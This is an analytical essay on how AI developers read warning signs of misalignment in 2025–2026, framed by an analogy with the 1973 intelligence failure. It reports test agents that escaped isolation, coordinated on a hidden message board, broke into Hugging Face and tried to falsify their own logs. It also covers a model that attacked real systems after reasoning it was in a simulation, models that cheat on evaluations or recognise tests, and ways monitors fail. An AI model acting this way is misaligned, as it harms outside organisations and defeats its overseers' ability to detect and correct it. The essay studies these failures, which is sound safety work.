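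A precautionary rule also does nothing until somebody suspects a problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that another OpenAI model escaped its test environment that summer while the company's new monitoring was not running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The company had decided where to look for evidence based on what it believed the model could do, much as Zeira's confidence had kept the listening devices switched off.

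### Anthropic's change of response

Anthropic originally made the stronger promise, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

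Anthropic removed the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026. It argued that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

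Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has shown that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety. It will then delay until it matches them. Outside these situations, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

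Anthropic therefore does not promise to stop in the situation that seems most likely in a close race, where several companies are near the threshold and some of them are careless. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals' models pose the same dangers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the Risk Report. OpenAI had made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model of critical risk if a rival had already released a comparable one.

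A weaker response to a crossed threshold may lead a company's staff to report warning signs more honestly. If crossing the threshold would stop the company's main product, they have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic has also promised more disclosure, with a Risk Report every three to six months and outside review in some cases. But an honest report protects people only if somebody acts on it, and under the policy that decision depends largely on the circumstances at the time.

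The February change mainly affected how Anthropic responds when an indicator is met, but the company has also changed the indicators themselves. It revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and its threshold for automated research in April and July.

### A doubling in the pace of AI progress

The threshold for automated research is the hardest to observe. It matters because AI systems that speed up AI research could produce better systems that speed it up further, until the other dangers on the list arrived almost together. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it finds a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires two judgements.

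The first judgement is that AI abilities overall are improving, or will improve, at twice the normal rate. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. A doubling means two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). The second judgement is that AI's contribution could plausibly account for much of the doubling, so the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration, though more staff or more computing power might also explain a faster year.

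Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic further clarified that it will not count the threshold as crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it believes progress would be far slower without AI. If training would become only three times as effective each year without AI tools, and the tools keep the figure at nine, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, because each year brings gains that would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9). The threshold would still not be crossed. Anthropic explains that the test is meant to detect the start of a runaway process, and that a steady pace suggests that whatever is slowing research down may continue to offset what AI adds. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

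Parts of this test favour caution, since an expected doubling is enough and AI need only be a plausible cause. The baseline is weaker, because as AI does more of the research, nobody can observe how fast the work would go without it, and the comparison rests increasingly on estimates by the people whose work is under review. OpenAI instead compares progress with the pace in 2024. One of its two tests for Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took that year, sustained for several months. That baseline cannot change, but OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and after several months at that pace the company would have gone through several generations of models. The other test, its leading indicator, is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

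### What would count as evidence of misalignment

None of the thresholds so far requires a developer to conclude that a model has the wrong aims. Anthropic's entry on misaligned systems comes closest by title, but its conditions are how much people rely on the system, what it has access to, and whether it has a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Google DeepMind's entry likewise concerns the ability to escape oversight. Anthropic promises to provide evidence on aims by describing its models' tendencies in its Risk Reports, but it also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

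OpenAI's framework describes conduct more specifically. Under the heading "Undermining Safeguards" it lists deception, collusion with the AI models that oversee a system, and planting weaknesses in safety code. This is only a research category, which means that OpenAI either cannot yet measure the behaviour rigorously or does not regard it as a direct cause of severe harm. No level of deception triggers a halt, but if a model has High or Critical ability in some other area, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work despite the behaviour it has discovered. The EU code lists tendencies for developers to consider, including resistance to having goals changed, but leaves each developer to decide what would be unacceptable. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its compliance with such rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes loss of control as a risk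 area.

The nearest thing to an if-then commitment about behaviour is an operating procedure from August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitors for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under a similar rule, AMAN's failure to disprove the Iraqi ambassador's telegram within half an hour would have triggered a precaution.

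The procedure covers a single activity and doesn't specify how many such alarms, or which kinds, would lead OpenAI to conclude that the model itself is misaligned and stop training it. The company did slow down that summer, partly because of misalignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in an interview quoted by the blog thezvi. So developers can respond to such evidence without a threshold. But outsiders can't know what degree of misalignment Altman would have tolerated, or whether a company under more commercial pressure would have set the same limit.

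One of OpenAI's tests for Astra could support a threshold fixed in advance. The testers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it had raised its alignment thresholds, but does not publish a rate at which it would have held Astra back.

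### From safety cases to written predictions

Developers have begun to handle misalignment through safety cases, a practice borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic produced an early one about sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages, with nine representative pathways to catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced training runs that use reinforcement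 learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and included guidelines for investigating misalignment incidents. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release.

The main advantage of a safety case over a list of warning indicators is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it is also an overall judgement, and AMAN's review of 5 October 1973 shows how analysts can maintain such a judgement by explaining away a long list of contrary observations. A developer could reduce that risk by writing down, for each pathway in the argument, what it would expect to see if the argument were wrong.

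Suppose one pathway involves a model disabling its monitor. Before training starts, the developer could record an estimate that a well-behaved model might do this by mistake in one in 1,000 large batches of tests, and a misaligned model in one in 20. A single occurrence would then have a likelihood ratio of 50, and would raise the estimated probability of misalignment from 2% to about 50%. An engineer might still suggest that the model had misunderstood its instructions. The estimate for a well-behaved model already includes such mistakes, so the engineer would need specific evidence, such as an ambiguous instruction in that batch. These figures are invented. Real ones would be rough, because nobody has a collection of known misaligned models on which to measure them, but colleagues could still hold the engineer to them.

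OpenAI's latest proposal concerns whether anyone could see such signs. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass the next limit. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits. They suggested measuring ability by combining perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with other tests. Pachocki has conceded that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published.

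According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman want the first limit to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably an observer can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning before it cheats is easier to monitor than one that does not. Monitorability differs from the other indicators because it determines how strongly the absence of warnings from them suggests that a model is behaving well. If models learn to leave such intentions out of their reasoning, a month without alarms will be little better evidence of good behaviour than the silence of Zeira's switched-off devices was of peace.

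## How warning signs from AI systems were read in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic gave AI models jobs in fictional companies and then put obstacles in the way of their goals. Some models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment and found some of it in models from every major provider it tested. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the behaviour arose "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use.

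### The charge that researchers find what they expect

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that experiments of this kind cannot support such conclusions. The twelve researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the blackmail scenario, a model plays a company's assistant and learns from an email that an employee is having an affair. The experimenters conceded in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that the model could produce harmful behaviour, but thought the result gave little indication of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting.

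Their objection concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often a harmless model would also resort to blackmail. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model would harm people in ordinary work to protect its goals. Such a model might blackmail the employee in 90% of runs. A model that merely follows the cues of a story might do so in 60%, because the story leaves it little else to do. The ratio is then 1.5, and one act of blackmail raises the estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the scenario also offered an honest way to reach the goal, the two rates might be 50% and 5%. The ratio would then be 10, and the same act would raise the estimate to about 53%.

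Summerfield and colleagues compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The trainers raised the animals almost as their own children, wanted them to succeed, and wrote down the most impressive signs without working out how often such signs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped his chimp Nim would one day interpret for him in the jungle, eventually recorded and counted every exchange. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, whose famous 16-sign sentence was a repeated request for an orange.

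In the same way, they argued, researchers who study scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) rely on anecdotes, omit control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, models played chess against a stronger program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues thought this justified the claim that o3 often cheated. But the experimenters' definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might have been bad ones.

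They proposed a simple control for experiments in which a model receives conflicting instructions and sometimes resists being shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better, and see whether it wavers as much as it does over shutdown. If so, the shutdown results may only show how models handle contradictory instructions.

The paper also offers an explanation for the errors. A small, close-knit group of people who expect very powerful AI soon wrote most of the studies, which creates a risk of groupthink. The KGB officers who searched for signs of a nuclear strike in the early 1980s had a similar problem, because their superiors had already decided what the signs meant. But a researcher's expectations do not make a result wrong, and Summerfield and colleagues did not claim that scheming was unlikely in future models. They wanted better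 experiments because they took the danger seriously.

Their point about controls applies to any experiment. Their complaint about contrived scenarios became weaker a year later, when OpenAI unintentionally gave its models tasks with no honest solution, on computers that let them reach the real world.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task forbade, in one case extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

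METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

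The highest of the three estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three are based on the same behaviour by the model. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does its assigned work. Someone worried about a break-in would care more about what the model can achieve by any means, and counting cheating as success comes closer to measuring that.

METR still had to decide whether the model was dangerously capable. Based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI abilities, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Using the trend as a prior is reasonable when a new measurement is so uninformative. But it would be a mistake to later cite the evaluation as new evidence that the trend had continued, because METR's conclusion was largely based on that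 trend.

The cheating also reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse, because OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and reported it. The model misbehaved openly and sometimes concealed what it had done, and the incidents OpenAI shared included an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

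That second step is necessary, because visible misbehaviour can be reassuring only if its absence is at least a little worrying. A developer who took visible misbehaviour as proof of good monitoring, and its later disappearance as proof of good training, would be reassured whatever happened. Better training could reduce misbehaviour, but METR thought that telling whether it had would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

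### The signs before the Hugging Face attack

METR published that evaluation on 26 June 2026 and counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models among the reassuring signs. The same day, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gained administrator rights over a server they were supposed to use only for fetching software. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on its employees' coding work, not research tests, so it offered little protection in this case.

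Between 11 and 13 July, agents from such tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Sign | Who saw it at the time | Response |
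|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to a shared software server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a request there for other agents, the start of an improvised message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| About 26 May | Agents use the board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious network activity | Responders, who trace it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
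| 4–5 July | The server fails late on 4 July; an alert the next day leads to evidence that agents had taken control of it | Responders | They take it offline on 5 July and block the known flaws; tests resume on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI staff | They ask, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert concerns OpenAI's own systems | Responders | They connect the tests with Hugging Face and begin containment |

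Hugging Face recognised part of what had happened before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had announced that a system of autonomous AI agents was responsible for the breach, though it did not know which company's model the agents used.

On 27 June the responders had two main ways to interpret the message board. The agents might have been gaming a test, as models often do, and the activity would then probably stay inside the test environment, or they might have been working their way out of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the evidence on the responders' screens would appear in 5% of tests with ordinary cheating and in 50% of tests from which agents would go on to attack real systems. Because the evidence is ten times as likely in the second case, seeing it would raise an estimated 2% chance of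 an attack to about 17%. Ordinary cheating would still be the more likely explanation, but stopping one test would do little harm compared with a break-in at another company.

These responders may have dealt with many alerts that came to nothing, and OpenAI does not report how many. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

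### Whether a belief in isolation delayed OpenAI

The published reports do not show that OpenAI's staff discounted the signs because they believed the tests were sealed off, though the table might suggest it. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not give one, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own response and the earlier incidents in training.

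Some evidence suggests such a belief. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and when it heard of the break-in, it first thought it might be a victim. But at least one team had seen agents on the internet in May, so not everyone at the company can have believed the isolation was complete.

The reports somewhat better support a different explanation, which is that knowledge in one part of the company apparently did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Wohlstetter found much the same problem at Pearl Harbor. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the responders'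 messages from 27 June and a record of what the team that saw the board in May told others.

### Why the agents attacked

Early reports gave a mild account of the agents' aims. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's investigators, who read some 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, came to a harsher view. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help other agents on the board find a way to cheat. An honest misunderstanding would rarely produce such reasoning, so the reasoning is strong evidence against the milder account.

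OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, highly persistent models and encouragement from other agents. Its figures support the first of these. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it gave the models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use.

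But an impossible task explains only why an agent got stuck. A well-behaved agent could have reported the problem and stopped. OpenAI's review of past training showed that cheating had increased during the runs that produced the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The model therefore already tended to cheat before these tests, and the impossible tasks gave it an opportunity to do so.

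The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its sample showed clear interest in doing so, and that about 7% had some small-scale success. A model might do this to escape human control or to fool an automatic grader. In the cases METR examined, the agents mentioned only the grader in their written reasoning, which makes the second explanation more probable, as far as that reasoning can be trusted.

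One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI itself described the behaviour as misaligned, so the disagreement is mainly about how far it would extend beyond these unusual tests. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR could not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Anthropic's breaches and its change of mind

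OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and within a day found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In August Anthropic searched transcripts that the first review had missed and found a fourth case, from January, so the first sign had gone unrecognised for about seven months. A wider scan of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

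In these tests, Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew it. This mistaken belief probably helps explain why nobody checked more carefully. But Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after such tests, so there is no sign that anyone read the evidence and dismissed it. The mistake is closer to leaving the listening devices in Egypt switched off than to misreading a report. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

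Anthropic first judged the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed and had treated real targets as part of an exercise. This explanation was plausible because such exercises often include realistic details. It also suited Anthropic, which used it to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The year was in fact 2026, and a real computer would almost certainly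 have shown it too, so the date was not evidence of a simulation.

Anthropic tested the innocent explanation in two ways. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies were much more likely to judge it real. This is like asking an analyst who has never heard of the Concept to interpret a single report from the canal. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous.

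If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, clearer evidence should usually have stopped it. Suppose an investigator thought the model was equally likely to be merely mistaken or reckless, and expected the attack to continue in 20% of reruns if it was mistaken and 80% if it was reckless. A continued attack would then be four times as likely if the model was reckless, and would raise the probability of recklessness from 50% to 80%. A separate incident also counts against the mistaken-belief explanation. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no false statement about isolation can explain that case.

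The tests also cast doubt on a hopeful sign. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When the company reran the episode, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Summerfield and colleagues had warned against treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its thoughts. Anthropic conceded much the same point, writing that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Summerfield and colleagues had feared that taking a model's words at face value would make it look more sinister than it was, but in Anthropic's case it made the model look more innocent. One of Anthropic's new automatic monitors made a similar mistake when the company ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript. It judged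 that nobody was being harmed because the model repeatedly said it was in a simulation.

After revising its view, Anthropic still found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### Signs that developers acted on

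Developers acted on some warning signs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February 2026 that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. A model that had learned to please a grader would be more likely to write such notes than one that was simply doing its tasks. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier point.

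That decision required little sacrifice. Anthropic made a larger one in April, when it suspended changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. But it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automatic monitors' warnings about faulty tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in training too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

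To check whether such faults mattered, Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this sort of control condition, and the result makes the February signs look more serious.

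After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. In August it paused some training of other models for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after stopping some training of unreleased models for several weeks. But by then the harm had occurred and become public, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that either company would stop for a sign that only its own staff could see.

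On 26 August Axios reported that OpenAI was still pausing some model work and had also delayed the release of Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running a related internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software server.

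It is uncertain how much can be learned about Astra from that episode. The two models belong to the same family, but OpenAI notes that they had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Delaying a product probably cost OpenAI more than stopping a research model it never meant to release, though the delay also came after the attack had become public.

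In the same report, OpenAI said it was drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. The list will include unauthorised coordination between agents, so the message board that responders found on 27 June would probably have qualified. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have helped only if the people receiving it were ready to stop the test, and responders had let the test continue after a security tool alerted them two weeks before the break-in.

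## Whether the lesson of 1973 applies to AI

OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board on 27 June 2026 and still let the test run. People who study AI risk disagree about whether clearer signs would lead OpenAI, or anyone else, to decide differently.

### Whether anyone will act on a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI because they expect it to kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that around 2010 people said the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in experiments, and the response was "a collective shrug". The models tried to escape only in a small fraction of runs, in contrived settings, and may just have been playing a role. Yudkowsky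 and Soares expect that a more competent attempt will be treated as old news. They also expect that any disaster that leaves time to react will come from a fairly weak system, and that developers will draw a convenient conclusion from it. After an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, companies might ask for permission to hurry ahead with AI for pandemic defence.

They wrote this in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some training, which is a stronger response than indifference, but both did so after their models had broken into other organisations.

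Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. A near miss does no damage, so people can treat it as a fault that has already been fixed. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor writes that one man's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug". The contributor also calls the usual definition of a warning shot circular, because people promise to believe in the risk once an event convinces them of it. Fixing an indicator in advance avoids this circularity only if sceptics say which event would change their view, and by how much.

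According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The question that mattered most to their disagreement was whether evaluators would discover an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a discovery would raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from a very low prior of 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten.

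Even a developer who accepts a warning may carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Each developer compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. Because the harm from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, a higher estimate of it doesn't change the comparison. If developers believe their own systems are safer than their rivals', a warning makes them speed up. In the model, a warning slows the race only if it leads to a change in what developers stand to gain or lose, for instance through legal liability. The pauses of 2026 are consistent with this, since subpoenas and bad publicity had given developers more to lose by carrying on.

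However, some governments have acted without waiting for a disaster. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026) reported in June that governments had taken notice of the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in the software that runs the internet. President Trump had just signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI. But hacking is a familiar threat from human enemies, so the order is weak evidence of how governments would treat signs of misalignment.

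*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that most people neglect AI risk because they aren't paying attention or don't understand it. If so, smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and public statements by experts, could be enough to make them take it seriously. The essay adds that politicians could safely wait for most past disasters to happen before acting, whereas AI threatens their own lives, as a war would. It also points out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. However, the first governments to understand it went on to build the weapons. One reader objected that people form such beliefs through emotion and need something visceral, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

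*Preparing for a warning shot* makes the more modest claim that officials find it easier to respond to a failure that has happened than to act on a forecast. The newsletter The Option Space compared historical cases and found that warnings led to international agreements when incentives already aligned and somebody had a remedy ready. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly conclude that a warning will help only people who have prepared for it.

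### Innocent explanations and false alarms

AI most resembles the 1973 case in how easily people can find innocent explanations for a model's behaviour. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, says in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that people often dismiss deceptive or manipulative behaviour in commercial systems as "glitches". Sometimes they are right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, and concludes that it is unclear whether such outputs foreshadow anything worse.

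False alarms do harm in both fields. *The AI Safety community* asks how campaigners can avoid "crying wolf" over every minor event without waiting for a major one that comes too late. Elazar reportedly lost credibility this way after May 1973. But an AI developer can often respond in smaller steps than a country that has to call up its reserves. Anthropic, for example, discarded three days of training.

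### Models that recognise tests

Egypt knew that Israel was watching the canal and made its preparations look innocent. AI models can also often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the model o3 during a stage of training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

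Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed this up in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). In one experiment, they told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain level would block its release. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased during training. When they reversed the rule, so that a low score would block release, it did not increase. The increase therefore depended on whether the model had a reason to underperform.

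Another of their results shows that good behaviour is hard to interpret. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs late in that stage and in 0.7% after the rest of its training. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. They are still working on ways to tell which explanation is right.

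Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies did best in its family. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, but could often still tell tests from real use. Counting only those mentions would have made the problem seem to be shrinking.

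It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) urges researchers to separate recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports an experiment that inserted remarks about being tested into models' reasoning. The results suggested that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. Anthropic instead suppressed a model's internal representation of being tested, in an experiment that *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes from one of the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The suppression moderately increased the model's misaligned behaviour, while random disturbances to its internal activity had much smaller effects.

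Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse when it recognises a test, because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. That was Mythos 5's stated reason for continuing its attack on real systems. Evaluation awareness therefore makes both alarming and reassuring results weaker evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

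### Experiments, profits and retraining

Unlike Israel after October 1973, Anthropic could rerun its Mythos 5 incident, this time with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and it learned more from the reruns than from the original transcript. But repetition removes only the effect of luck. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in their models' judgements of real-use transcripts depended on which model had written the transcript, and that this could change the rankings. Every model they used as a judge rated conversations written by one Claude model as most like real use. Repeating the flawed comparison would only have increased confidence in the same wrong ranking. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that a pass is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in different circumstances, because models that behave identically in a test may behave differently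 in use.

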